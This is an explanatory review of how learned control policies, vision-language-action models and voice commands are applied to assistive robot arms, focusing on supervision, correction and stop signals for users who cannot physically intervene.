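# Learned control policies and spoken commands on assistive robot arms for users who cannot physically intervene

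## Assistive arms, their users and the move from scripted to learned control

An assistive arm is a robot arm that handles objects for a person with limited use of their arms. It is mounted on the person's wheelchair or on a small wheeled base, and people use it to drink, eat, open doors and pick up dropped objects. Most owners drive it with a joystick. Researchers are now trying to replace the joystick with ordinary spoken commands and a policy, a function that computes the robot's next movements from camera images and the robot's state. The usual methods for keeping such a policy safe assume a person who can grab the robot, press a stop button or correct it, but many people who need an assistive arm can do none of these things.

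### The users and the two forms of arm

*Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that over nine million people in the United States have a self-care disability, though only some of them would want a robot arm. The conditions that commonly lead people to use one leave them with very different abilities, and those abilities determine which controls they can operate.

| Condition | Movement that often remains | Speech |
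|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord injury in the neck | Head and face; after a lower neck injury also the shoulders, elbow bending and some wrist movement | Usually clear, but weak or interrupted in people on a ventilator |
| Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) | Shrinks over months or years; eye movement usually lasts longest | Slurs, and many people lose it |
| Cerebral palsy | Often movement in all limbs, but stiff, involuntary or imprecise | Anything from unaffected to hard for strangers to follow |
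| Muscular dystrophy | Fingers often outlast shoulders and upper arms | Usually clear, quieter as the breathing muscles weaken |
| Stroke | Often one good side | May be slurred (dysarthria), or the person may lose words |

Individuals vary widely within each row. In *Development of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control System for Assistive Robotic Manipulators* (2022), by Ding, Styler and colleagues, a 36-year-old man with an incomplete spinal cord injury at the sixth neck vertebra used a two-axis joystick and two switches on his armrest. Other people use a chin joystick, and *Control of a Wheelchair-Mounted 6DOF Assistive Robot With Chin and Finger Joysticks* describes one that has the same basic functions as the finger version. Someone with late ALS may be able to control a device only with their eyes. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2026) points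 out that people with disabilities this severe already depend on devices such as speech computers and ventilators. Every additional screen or sensor makes daily life more complicated.

Assistive arms are either mounted on a wheelchair or built into a mobile manipulator, which has its own driving base. A wheelchair-mounted arm, such as the Jaco from the Canadian company Kinova, travels with its user, who steers it through the wheelchair's drive control, as *Efficient Self-Attention Model for Speech Recognition-Based Assistive Robots Control* explains. It stays close enough to reach the user's mouth and lap, and therefore close enough to hit the user. *Dusty* describes an early mobile manipulator that retrieves dropped objects, and Hello Robot's Stretch is a current example. A mobile manipulator can go to the kitchen while the user stays in bed, but the user can then watch it only through a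 camera, if at all. The two forms may merge. *ATDev gives update on its journey building autonomous wheelchairs* (Wessling and Demaitre, 2026) describes a planned wheelchair with an arm that its owner could send to the refrigerator from bed.

### Fetching a cup by joystick

A joystick moves along two axes, sometimes three, while an arm has six or seven joints and a gripper. Designers therefore divide the arm's movements into modes, so that the same push of the stick does different things depending on which mode is active. Ding and colleagues give a two-axis joystick four modes: one for moving the hand forward, back and sideways, one for height and wrist roll, one for tilting and turning the wrist, and one for the gripper. To pick up a cup, the user slides the hand towards it, switches mode to lower the hand, switches again to level the wrist, returns to the first mode to bring the fingers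 around the cup, and switches once more to close them.

With a joystick, a practised user can pick up any cup from any shelf without advance setup, but doing so takes time and attention. Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, interviewed daily users of the Jaco arm, who named mode switching as a key problem. Even for able-bodied people, switching took about 17.4% of execution time. Wang and colleagues had eleven people without disabilities do three kitchen tasks. With the standard modes, they needed on average 111.9 seconds, 11.1 mode switches and 52.7 pauses per task. A new mapping, in which the hand travels the way it points, reduced these to 76.8 seconds, 7.4 switches and 31.2 pauses, so a good part of the burden comes from the mapping rather than the joystick. Users can also make mode errors. *In-home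 and remote use of robotic body surrogates* defines a mode error as a correct command given in the wrong mode, which can spill a full cup held in the gripper.

Under the usual joystick scheme, the arm moves only while the user pushes the stick, so letting go stops it. Later methods lose this property.

### Fetching a cup by script

Ding and colleagues automated the fiddly final reach, grip and lift. Each object carries a printed square tag. The user drives the arm roughly towards the cup until the wrist camera detects the tag and a circle appears over it on a touchscreen. When the user taps the circle, the software reads the cup's shape, size and position relative to the tag from a file. It then selects an action from a library that the engineers wrote beforehand, computes a path around the known obstacles, and moves the arm along it to grip and lift the cup. If the planner finds no path,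 the arm returns to its home position, and the software either plans again or prompts the user to drive.

This is one kind of shared autonomy, meaning control in which the person's input and the robot's own program or policy together determine the motion. Some researchers use "shared autonomy" only for systems where the software decides when to take over, and "shared control" for those where the user decides. The wider sense is more useful here because the newer systems mix the two.

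Someone has to prepare every action the arm can perform. The cabinet door in this system needed five waypoints along a 75-degree arc and a thicker handle. In bench tests, the automatic actions succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials. The failures came from path planning and from loose grips, which were probably due to small errors in locating the tag. Wang and colleagues consider tags and predefined waypoints impractical in actual use. That may be too harsh for one person's ten daily objects, but it is hard to dispute for a whole home.

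Hand-designed motions have also been used for bathing. *RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that washes, rinses and dries the forearm of a person in bed. Colour and thermal cameras photograph the arm, and a neural network labels each pixel as background, dry skin, water or soap. The planner then places waypoints across the relevant region and joins them with long, firm strokes for washing and rinsing, or with lifting and patting for drying. These motions are modelled on caregivers' practice and were checked by occupational therapists. Twelve people tried the robot, eleven of them without mobility limitations and one who had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years. They rated the full bath 4.83 out of 5 for comfort and 4.33 for performance. The participant with multiple sclerosis lay with the forearm turned in a way the team had not prepared for, and all three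 tasks still worked, though soap and water stayed underneath the arm. The robot's main weakness is that it plans each path before moving and does not change it if the arm jerks or trembles, although its controller adjusts the pressure throughout. Madan and colleagues give tremor as a reason to move to policies that react.

### The 2025 study with power wheelchair users

The best evidence from intended users on scripted help came from the same Pittsburgh group as the tagged-cup work. Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 21 people for *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*. They used the first five to revise the protocol, because the original six-hour session exhausted them, and lost four more to illness and scheduling. Of the remaining twelve, aged 20 to 77, four had spinal cord injuries, three had cerebral palsy, two had muscular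 dystrophy, and one each had post-polio syndrome, a nerve disease and spinal stenosis. All twelve were new to robot arms.

Each did a drinking task of six steps and a popcorn task of ten, twice with the tag-and-touchscreen system and then twice by joystick alone, with five minutes allowed per step. The drinking results, with times averaged over successful attempts only:

| Step | Success, joystick | Success, with scripted help | Time, joystick | Time, with scripted help |
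|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp cabinet handle | 91.3% | 100% | 50.7 s | 42.3 s |
| Open cabinet | 39.1% | 100% | 31.3 s | 15.5 s |
| Grasp cup | 95.7% | 95.7% | 106.9 s | 47.9 s |
| Fill cup | 100% | 95.7% | 65.4 s | 78.7 s |
| Bring cup to mouth | 95.7% | 91.3% | 65.6 s | 52.9 s |
| Put cup down | 95.7% | 91.3% | 61.7 s | 36.9 s |

With 23 attempts per cell, the gap between 91.3% and 95.7% is a single attempt. On the cabinet, however, only nine of 23 joystick attempts succeeded, because opening a door means moving and turning the hand at once, which a two-axis stick cannot do. The script also did better at pouring the popcorn kernels, with 100% success in 29.5 seconds, against 78.2% in 134.8 seconds by joystick. The script did worse at opening the microwave (83.3% against 100%). Two participants interrupted the alignment out of impatience, one planned path ran into the table, and once bright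 sunlight washed out the tag.

Median workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, fell from 40.4 to 22.5 for drinking and from 50.4 to 24.6 for popcorn. Even so, only six people preferred the scripted help, while five preferred the joystick and one liked both. Those who chose the joystick cited control and flexibility, and several enjoyed trying to beat the machine. In an earlier study from the group, *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2024), participants preferred manual control even though they found it more demanding.

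The fixed order gave the joystick trials the benefit of practice, so the gains from scripted help are if anything understated. More serious limits are that the arm was clamped to a table in a laboratory, that everyone first had to learn to operate it by joystick, and that only three of the twelve participants had severe loss of arm function. The software also carried the cup only to a point above the middle of the table, and the user steered it the rest of the way to their face. So before learned policies arrived, researchers had shown that people with impairments could complete long tasks with scripted help, but only in a prepared room and with controls that many others could not operate. Nine of the twelve said they would try the arm before asking a caregiver, especially when alone.

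### Fetching a cup by imitation

A learned policy replaces the tags and the action library with demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task, usually by steering the robot. *VILAS* (An, Khezam and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method. An operator moves a small replica of the arm, the real arm copies it joint by joint, and at every time step a computer stores the joint angles, two camera images and a line of text naming the task. Imitation learning then adjusts the policy network until it reproduces what the operator did. In its simplest form, training looks for the weights θ of the policy π that maximise the sum of log π_θ(a | o) over all recorded time steps, where o is the camera images and joint angles and a is the action the operator took.

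Xiao and Cossovich (2026), in *VoiceGuard*, applied this to a cup, using a low-cost arm beside a wheelchair tray. They recorded 50 demonstrations for each pairing of object and destination and trained a separate module on each set. The arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Most failures were missed grasps, and success varied with the lighting and the background. Lab members ran every trial; a study with wheelchair users was still under ethics review.

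The trouble with light and background is an example of distribution shift, the difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. Sunlight also made the script fail, but the script had an explicit requirement that the camera find the tag. A learned policy's requirements depend on what the recordings happened to contain, and nobody has written them down. Errors also compound. If the hand drifts a centimetre from where the operator would have had it, the wrist camera's view differs slightly from the recordings, so the next movement is a little worse and the view after that differs even more.

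### "Bring me the cup": how a vision-language-action model runs

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that engineers build on a vision-language model, a network already trained to relate pictures to text. It takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions, so one network can serve many tasks. A user could say "bring me the cup" and speech software would turn the words into the instruction. Zhang, Dossa and colleagues (2026), in *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation*, had users choose the object by looking at it for three seconds and the action by imagining an arm movement, a route that needs no speech. Their robot then ran a VLA called π0.5 in a loop:

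1. Three cameras take pictures, and the computer reads the position and orientation of the hand and the opening of the gripper.
2. The network combines these with the instruction. OpenVLA, a similar model that *Robotic Assistant* (2025) describes, does this with two image encoders and a language model of seven billion parameters.
3. Out comes an action chunk, a short run of future movements. Here it holds 25 small changes to the hand and gripper, two seconds' worth at 12.5 per second.
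4. The arm carries out the first ten, which takes 0.8 seconds.
5. The software drops the other fifteen, takes new pictures and starts again. This is replanning.

The replanning interval is a design choice that affects the person in front of the arm. An and colleagues let their arm finish each chunk of 50 movements, at 20 per second, before replanning, which makes the motion smoother and requires fewer calls to the model. But for those 2.5 seconds, the arm relies on pictures taken before the chunk began. If the cup slides or the user turns their head in that time, the policy does not respond until the next call.

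The chunk starts as random noise. In models like π0.5, the network has learned a velocity field v, and the software moves the noisy chunk, a, in steps along da/dt = v(a, s), where s stands for the images, the instruction and the robot's state. At t = 1 the chunk has become a usable motion. Different starting noise can produce a different motion from the same images.

This is one reason why people can't predict a VLA's behaviour by reading it, as they can with a script. With Ding and colleagues' system, an engineer can open the files, see how wide the cup is supposed to be, check which action may follow a grasp, and know that a failed plan sends the arm home. A loose grip still caused a failure there, but someone could trace it to a tag reading. In a VLA, what training has taught about cups is spread over billions of weights that are also used for drawers and doors, so there is no entry for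 "cup" to inspect or correct. People learn what the model does by running it many times. The failures that An and colleagues saw are just as hard to trace. The gripper sometimes opened in transit and dropped the fruit, or the arm went back to the spot where it had already picked something up. The model also doesn't signal that it has failed. Zhang and colleagues trained an extra output that estimates progress, so that the software could tell when a task was finished, but because their method does not detect failures, they also reset the arm after 40 seconds.

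The preparation a VLA needs depends on how reliable it has to be. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on about 90 minutes of demonstrations of nine tasks and tested it on eight of them with 18 healthy participants. It brought the mug to the participant's face in all 18 attempts. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used π0.5 without any such fine-tuning, and VLAs generally do much worse in rooms and with objects they were not trained on. Seventeen able-bodied novices had seven minutes to rearrange a table, with sub-tasks such as opening a drawer, putting a grape in it and putting a pen in a cup. They completed 13.7% of the sub-tasks by giving voice commands to the VLA alone, compared with 96.3% using a joystick alone.

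Song and colleagues then combined the two in a closer form of shared autonomy than tapping a circle. The VLA does the reaching. When a small model on the wrist camera detects that contact is near, and the VLA is about to open or close the gripper, the software holds back that gripper action and signals the user to take the joystick. The joystick command u then reshapes the chunk as the VLA generates it, following p(a | u) ∝ p(u | a) p(a). Here p(a) is the VLA's spread of likely motions, and p(u | a) measures how well a motion fits the command. A single setting, the assumed uncertainty of u, determines how much authority the person has. Sub-task success rose to 91.3%, and participants had to give input 56.5% of the time. They found it less work than using the joystick alone but trusted it less.

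Song and colleagues acknowledge that the method can repair clumsy contact but cannot reliably correct a VLA that has misunderstood the instruction or gone to the wrong place. The method also assumes that the user can take hold of a joystick within moments of the signal. Todd Roberts, who runs ATDev, the company behind the planned wheelchair, told Wessling and Demaitre that a robot arm needs a different order of reliability when its user cannot hit an emergency stop or move out of the way.

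## Working out what supervision the user can give

A policy that sometimes fails can still be usable if somebody reliably catches the failures. In a laboratory, a researcher sitting next to the arm with a controller usually does this, but at home it may be the person the arm is feeding. A team putting a learned policy on an assistive arm therefore has to find out which parts of the researcher's job the user can do and who, if anyone, will do the rest.

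### Why a copied policy needs correcting

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) bound how much a policy's errors can compound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the policy picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε at each step, measured in situations from the expert's own demonstrations, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε, where the loss at each step is at most 1. The bound grows with T² because the first mistake can come at any step and can take the arm into situations that no demonstration covers, where every remaining step may go wrong too.

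If a policy has an independent ε = 1% chance of deviating at each movement, its chance of completing 100 movements without a deviation is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Zhang and colleagues' mug-carrying arm makes 12.5 movements per second, so a run of that length takes eight seconds. A policy that never recovers from its first deviation spends on average about 37 of the 100 movements off course. Doubling the run to 200 movements triples that to about 114. A policy that recovers at once makes on average one bad movement in 100 and two in 200, or Tε in a run of T movements.

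Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") as a way to get close to that second case. Engineers run the current policy, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The engineers add these labelled situations to the demonstrations, retrain the policy and repeat, so the training data come to include the policy's own mistakes and how to recover from them. The extra cost then falls to about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the hand drifts two centimetres to the left of a cup, the expert can correct it in a few steps, so u is small. When the arm spills hot tea in someone's lap, no expert can undo it, and u can be as large as T. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the mistakes that matter most in personal care. It also assumes idealised training, and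 the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that it does not guarantee performance from a finite amount of data.

Theorists disagree about how much of DAgger's success in practice comes from fixing this compounding. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) points out that the experiments in DAgger's favour rarely separate this benefit from the effect of the training loss, and for discrete actions a better loss may remove the error's dependence on task length. Robot movements are continuous, though, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors there can grow exponentially with task length, even in systems that look harmless. Action chunks and policies that generate motion from noise, as current VLAs do, reduced the growth in its experiments. But if the physical system may be unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential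 growth, so someone has to interact with the running robot.

### Who does the correcting

In the original DAgger, the expert labels actions without steering. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that this is unsafe and that people label badly when the machine does not respond to them. In their driving experiments, the expert watched and took over when necessary. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) wanted to spare people the constant watching, so their *ThriftyDAgger* software requests help when several copies of the policy disagree, which suggests an unfamiliar state, or when a learned estimate of the chance of success drops. They mention bringing an eating utensil to someone's mouth as a moment that may be familiar and still need help.

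Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as C × (L + I), where C is the number of handovers, L the time lost in each switch and I the number of corrective actions per handover. L is small for a supervisor already holding a controller, but it can easily exceed I for someone who selects letters or buttons by eye. The only way to reduce that person's burden is for the robot to ask for help less often.

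Takeover by hand remains the normal method in 2025 and 2026. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence trained a VLA that made espresso for 13 hours straight. During training, an expert watched some of the runs and steered the robot out of trouble. They describe these interventions as disruptive and uneven in quality even when experts make them. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) updated a two-armed robot's policy in sessions of under an hour, with an operator who took over through virtual-reality controllers and confirmed every success by hand. In *ALOE* (2026), the operator takes over when the robot is about to drop a phone. If the policy fails or runs out of time, the operator puts the scene back to the point of failure and demonstrates the fix. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) requires more of the body, since operators correct a robot hand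 by moving their own arm and hand.

The everyday tools also require a supervisor who can physically intervene. The manual for LeRobot, the open-source toolkit Xiao and Cossovich used to run their tray-side arm, assigns the space bar to pausing the policy and the tab key to starting a correction. Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* lists a foot pedal as an alternative, but the correction mode still requires a steering device. Even work that adds speech can depend on physical corrections. In *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025), a supervisor physically corrects the arm, and a rule turns the direction of that correction into a short sentence for training.

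Some recent work greatly reduces how much a person has to steer. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained software to choose between the policy, a return to a demonstrated path and a scripted controller. Across five tasks, human intervention fell from 54.03% with a standard method to 0.77%, and success rose from 83.67% to 89.67%. This is a large gain for users who tire easily, but the intervention figure doesn't include watching, and Lin and colleagues kept a person with a six-axis controller as the safety override. A user who rarely has to intervene must still be able to do so when safety depends on it.

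### The same hands in testing

Published success rates also depend on having someone present who can physically intervene. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoEval* that an evaluator normally stays for the whole test to supervise the robot, put the objects back and score the result. Evaluating one model, OpenVLA, took more than 2,500 runs and over 100 hours of this work. According to *From Rollout to Reset* (2026), people still set up the scene before every run in standard real-robot benchmarks. In *RegHarness* (2026), which used a Kinova arm, the operator could rearrange the objects by hand and retry a failed step up to three times. That is reasonable in a feasibility test, but a user who is alone cannot set an overturned cup upright for another try.

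Leaving emergency stops out of the results hides even more of the supervision a policy needed. *EndoRSI* (2026) describes a robot that learns to steer an endoscope into a 10-millimetre opening in a silicone model. The operator could only end the attempt or press the emergency stop, and pressed it for unsafe paths, sudden advances and imminent collisions. With one version of the policy, the operator had to press it 16 times in a row, and the team abandoned the series. Most robot papers don't report how often the operator pressed the stop. Developers of assistive arms should report every stop next to the success rate, along with what the arm was about to do, because the user may be unable to prevent the harm that the tester prevented.

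Engineers have automated much of the tester's work, mostly by keeping people away from the arm. Zhou and colleagues trained software to score runs and reset scenes, and their test cells needed a person only three times in 24 hours. *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) cut the human time for 100 runs from four hours to five minutes, with acrylic walls around the objects, forbidden zones, limits on speed and force, and remote intervention. An arm that brings a drink to someone's mouth cannot have a forbidden zone around that person.

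### The five parts of supervision

The laboratory operator's job has five parts, though an able-bodied person does them so quickly that they look like one:

1. **Noticing** that something has changed, such as a cup starting to tilt.
2. **Judging** whether the change is a mistake or part of the task.
3. **Signalling in time**, so that the command reaches the arm before the harm is done.
4. **Acting**, which means replacing the bad movement with a good one.
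5. **Repairing** what went wrong by wiping up, picking up or moving the person back into position.

The table applies these to three users. Its entries are inferences from the abilities each condition usually leaves intact, so an occupational therapist would have to check them against the actual person.

| Part | C5 spinal cord injury, voice and joystick | Late ALS, gaze only | Alone in bed at night |
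|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Good while the arm is in view, but the person may not feel it pressing on a hand or leg | Usually feels contact, but cannot turn to look | Poor: dark, perhaps asleep, with the robot possibly in another room |
| Judging | Good | Often good, though ALS affects thinking in some people | Good once fully awake |
| Signalling in time | Usually, by voice or by joystick | Takes seconds, and fails if the tracker loses the eyes | Only if a microphone or switch is still within reach |
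| Acting | Yes, slowly and one mode at a time | Choices from a menu, hardly any steering | Rarely |
| Repairing | Can fetch a dropped object with the arm, cannot dry a lap | No | No, until someone comes |

The first column comes closest to what developers assume. Someone with a C5 injury can typically move the shoulder and bend the elbow but not use the hand, and can often push a joystick through an adapted handle. This person can take over as Song and colleagues' participants did, though more slowly, but cannot lean away or push the gripper aside while doing so.

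A person with late ALS has to use their eyes both to watch the cup and to press buttons on the screen, and cannot do both at once. Selecting by gaze also takes time. Zhang and colleagues asked users to look at an object for three seconds to choose it. A dedicated stop button could be quicker, but if it responded instantly, every glance at it would stop the arm. As the arm approaches the mouth, it may also pass between the eye tracker and the face, cutting off the user's only signal when they may most need to stop it.

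Action chunks leave the user even less time to respond. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) explains that part of an unsuitable motion may already have run before the operator can see what it leads to. The paper's solution is to show the planned motion in the workspace through a headset, so that the operator can take over before the error happens. This may help a slow user more than a quick one, provided that the arm also waits for approval before it comes near the body. Otherwise, the preview ends before a user who needs three seconds to make a selection can respond.

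In *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the software requests help from an expert. If the expert's first action is to undo the robot's last movement, the software counts the request as late and lowers its alarm threshold for the next run. The idea would suit an assistive arm, but the method needs an expert who then finishes the task by steering, and an eye-tracker user makes no steering movement to compare with the robot's. Takeover can also cause sudden movements. *ROVE* (2026) cites work in which a mismatch at the handover made a robot hand jump, which would be much worse at someone's lips than over a table.

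The third column describes a situation rather than a diagnosis. The man with the C5 injury may be in it every night, when his joystick is on the wheelchair across the room. A team should therefore assess each situation, and repeat the assessment as a condition like ALS progresses. The simplest way is to stage errors with the arm at a safe distance, for example by sending it to the wrong cup, and time how long the user's signal takes to arrive. The tests should include an evening when the user is tired as well as a morning when they are rested. Slow responses matter more than the average, because the arm has to be safe in those cases too.

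### What Assistron asks of its user

In Assistron, by Song and colleagues, a VLA does the reaching and the user controls the gripper with a joystick. The user has less to watch for because the system defines in advance when help is needed, at each grasp and release, and signals those moments with an on-screen notice and a vibration in the joystick. An image network detects these moments. The team trained it by labeling every image from the two seconds before a change of grip as a positive example, and it classified 81.2% of test images correctly. That figure is accuracy per image, so it does not show how many grasps the system would fail to signal.

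Once the user pushes the stick, the software converts the push into joint speeds, u, and repeats them over the length of the chunk. At each stage t of generating the chunk, it adds this term to the VLA's own velocity:

g ≈ ((1 − t)/t) · [ ((1 − t)²/((1 − t)² + t²)) I + Σ ]⁻¹ (u − â)

Here â is the VLA's current estimate of the finished motion, so u − â is the difference between the user's command and that estimate. I is the identity matrix, and Σ sets the assumed uncertainty of the command, so a smaller Σ means a stronger pull towards the command. The pull falls to zero as t approaches 1, when the motion is complete. On a drawer task, this method lowered the typical acceleration from 12.30 to 2.97 rad/s² compared with an earlier method that starts the generation from the user's command, which is desirable in an arm that works close to people.

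The VLA's 13.7% success rate without help reflects a hard test as well as a weak policy, since the same VLA succeeded in about 47% of runs on RoboArena, a shared benchmark. With Assistron, the able-bodied novices succeeded nearly as often as with the joystick alone but took slightly longer, at 324.5 seconds against 305.9. They had to give input for 56.5% of the time, 41.7% on the joystick and 14.8% speaking, so they still steered for more than two minutes per run. Those who were slow with the joystick alone saved the most time with Assistron, but some of that correlation is probably an artefact, because the time saved is calculated from the joystick time.

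The person with the C5 injury could plausibly use this system, which would roughly halve their steering. The person with late ALS could use neither the stick nor, in most cases, the voice commands. The signal also doesn't cover every failure. In one run the VLA stayed at an open drawer after the participant had told it to fetch a grape, and the participant had to notice this and pull the arm back. Letting go of the stick stops an ordinary joystick-driven arm, but here the VLA resumes, even if the user's hand slipped off.

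### Users who supervise well and want control

Many of these users would say, with reason, that they can supervise. Someone who has directed caregivers for twenty years knows how a cup should approach their mouth and will often spot a bad angle before an engineer does. In home interviews reported in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024), people wanted always to be in control of a robotic aid and were wary of what a fully autonomous one might do when it failed. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), people with limited arm movement rated how much automation they would like from 0 to 10. Answers peaked at 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a three-week comparison in which people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied steering by hand, although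 full autonomy took much less effort.

This is good evidence about what people want, and it agrees with the split preferences in Styler and colleagues' trial. It shows that the user should do the judging wherever possible, but it has little bearing on whether a signal arrives in time. Most of the people interviewed at home could operate only one or two axes of control. They also wanted time without a caregiver, when nobody is there to repair anything.

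The two can be reconciled if the user decides what the arm does and when, and a late or missing signal causes a pause rather than an injury. In practice the arm would move slowly near the body and wait for a yes before contact. This takes time and can become irritating, and some users will want to switch it off for tasks they trust the arm to do. If the robot instead inferred from indirect cues when to act, it would save effort. *Control Without Control* (2026) describes two assistive systems of this kind and notes that users may lose the feeling of being in charge.

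### A remote operator as the supervisor

A remote operator could intervene when the user cannot. The closest evidence is from a study of robot fleets by Hoque and colleagues, in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. When the robots requested help only in unfamiliar or risky states, the people did 58% better at their own task and the robots 80% better at theirs than with the next best method. The study did not involve robots working near a person's face or operators connecting over home internet.

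Which failures a remote operator can handle depends on the delay before they can respond. Video over a home connection adds perhaps a few tenths of a second, which is tolerable if the operator is already watching. An operator on call first has to open the feed and understand the scene, which may take half a minute. That is soon enough if the arm is holding a cup above the table, but if it is pressing a spoon against someone's teeth, limits built into the arm have to protect the user.

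Watching one arm around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. Sharing an operator among several arms costs less, but users may have to wait for help. If each arm needs help 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the operator is already busy with another arm when a user calls is about 4% with three arms per operator and about 32% with twenty. Real calls would bunch together at mealtimes and bedtime, so the true chance would be higher.

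The remote operator's camera lets a stranger see the user eating, in bed and perhaps undressed, and the user can't reach over to cover the lens. Only some users will accept this in exchange for a night without a caregiver in the house. A fair arrangement would keep the feed off until the user or an alarm turns it on, show clearly when someone is watching, and let the user end the call with the same signal that stops the arm. It would still not cover the fifth part of supervision, because the remote operator can steer the gripper away from a spilled drink but can't come and change the sheets.

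## Giving the user a way to stop the arm, and limiting what it can do

Someone who cannot steer a robot arm can often still give one deliberate signal, such as a word, a puff of air or a turn of the head. That signal is enough to stop the arm safely if it reaches the motors in time and the arm is harmless once stopped. Some signals will come late or not at all, so the arm also needs limits on speed, reach and force that apply even without a signal.

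### Stop signals that need no hands

A user can stop the arm with a spoken keyword while still watching it, and a visitor can use the keyword too. The keyword works least well while the arm is giving the user a drink, because nobody can say "stop" clearly with a cup at their lips. People on ventilators may also have to wait for the part of the breath on which they can speak. A sip-and-puff switch, which the user works by sucking or blowing on a tube, has a similar problem, because the tube and the cup both have to be at the user's mouth.

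A user can press a head switch without speaking, even while drinking, but only when their head is near it, and reclining the seat can put it out of reach. Connecting one to Kinova's Jaco arm should be simple because the arm has six sockets for ordinary button plugs.

Stopping the arm by gaze is harder, because a stop button that ignores stray glances is slow to respond. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a feeding robot whose on-screen stop button fills the whole browser while the arm is moving, so that a click anywhere in it stops the arm. A gaze version could let someone who watches the arm directly stop it with any brief look at the screen. This would not work for a person in bed who follows the arm through a camera picture on that screen.

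Muscle signals can be about as quick as speech. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), a man with complete quadriplegia drove a Stretch robot around his home during a twelve-day study by attempting hand gestures. He wore a sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm. The software classifies the muscle activity every 40 ms and acts when at least six of the last eleven classifications agree, which takes 240 to 440 ms. But the sleeves shift and the skin's conductivity changes, so the researchers retrained the classifier a median of twice a day. A classifier that needs retraining this often should not be the only way to stop the arm.

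A caregiver with a remote can stop the arm quickly, but only while nearby and watching. The safest arrangement is two stop signals that fail for different reasons, such as a spoken word and a head switch. The drawback is that a signal reserved for stopping can't also be used for steering, which matters for people who can operate only one or two axes, like most of those interviewed in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*.

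### A signal to stop, or a signal to keep going

The alternative is to let the arm move only while the user keeps sending a signal, as with an ordinary joystick. The two arrangements fail in different ways.

| Event | A signal stops the arm | The arm moves only while a signal is held |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | No effort until it is needed, when it may be too weak | Tiring, but the arm stops when the user gives up |
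| Spasm | May prevent the signal, or cause a needless stop | May hold the switch closed, so the arm keeps going |
| Lost connection | The arm carries on, and the fault shows only when a stop fails | The arm stops |
| User falls asleep or faints | The arm carries on | The arm stops |

Holding a command is safer in every row of the table except spasm. Yang and colleagues' robot moves slowly for the first three seconds of a sustained command, after which the arm moves twice as fast and the base turns four times as fast. This helps a user cross a room, but the robot would also speed up if the software classified a long spasm as a gesture. Industrial robot controllers guard against a clenched hand with a three-position switch, which permits movement only in the middle position, so letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot. Designers could do the same with air pressure or muscle activity by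 treating any signal well above the user's usual strength as a stop.

Some people cannot hold a signal. In *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots* (2023), most of the ten participants with motor impairments preferred a mode in which the robot moves while they press and stops when they release. But one participant could not complete the task with the default settings because their head array, a set of switches around the head, could not do a press-and-hold.

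The standard remedy for a lost connection is to have the stop device send a short message several times a second to confirm that it is working. The motor controller halts the arm when the messages stop arriving. Yang and colleagues already send commands ten times a second over a local wireless network, so halting after three missing messages would take about 0.3 seconds. But every wireless dropout would then stop the arm, perhaps while it is holding a cup to someone's lips.

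It is reasonable to let the policy run unless the user signals it to stop while the arm is far from the body, and to have the arm make its final approach only while the user holds a signal, if the user can do so. Users who cannot hold a signal need the slow approach and the "yes" before contact described earlier.

### VoiceGuard's stop path

Xiao and Cossovich's tray-side arm has a spoken stop that avoids the slowest and least reliable parts of the system. Two detectors run on a laptop. One waits for a wake phrase, which opens a connection to a cloud language model. The other is always on, listens for "stop" and "pause", and sends the command straight to the arm's controller, bypassing the software that checks requests. Stopping the arm therefore needs no internet connection or model call.

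In the test, the word "stop" halted the arm 20 times out of 20 while it was approaching its target. The median time from the end of the word to the last joint movement was 210 ms, which does not show how long the slowest stop took. Lab members did the testing on a fixed tray, so it did not cover a kitchen with the radio on or users with impaired speech.

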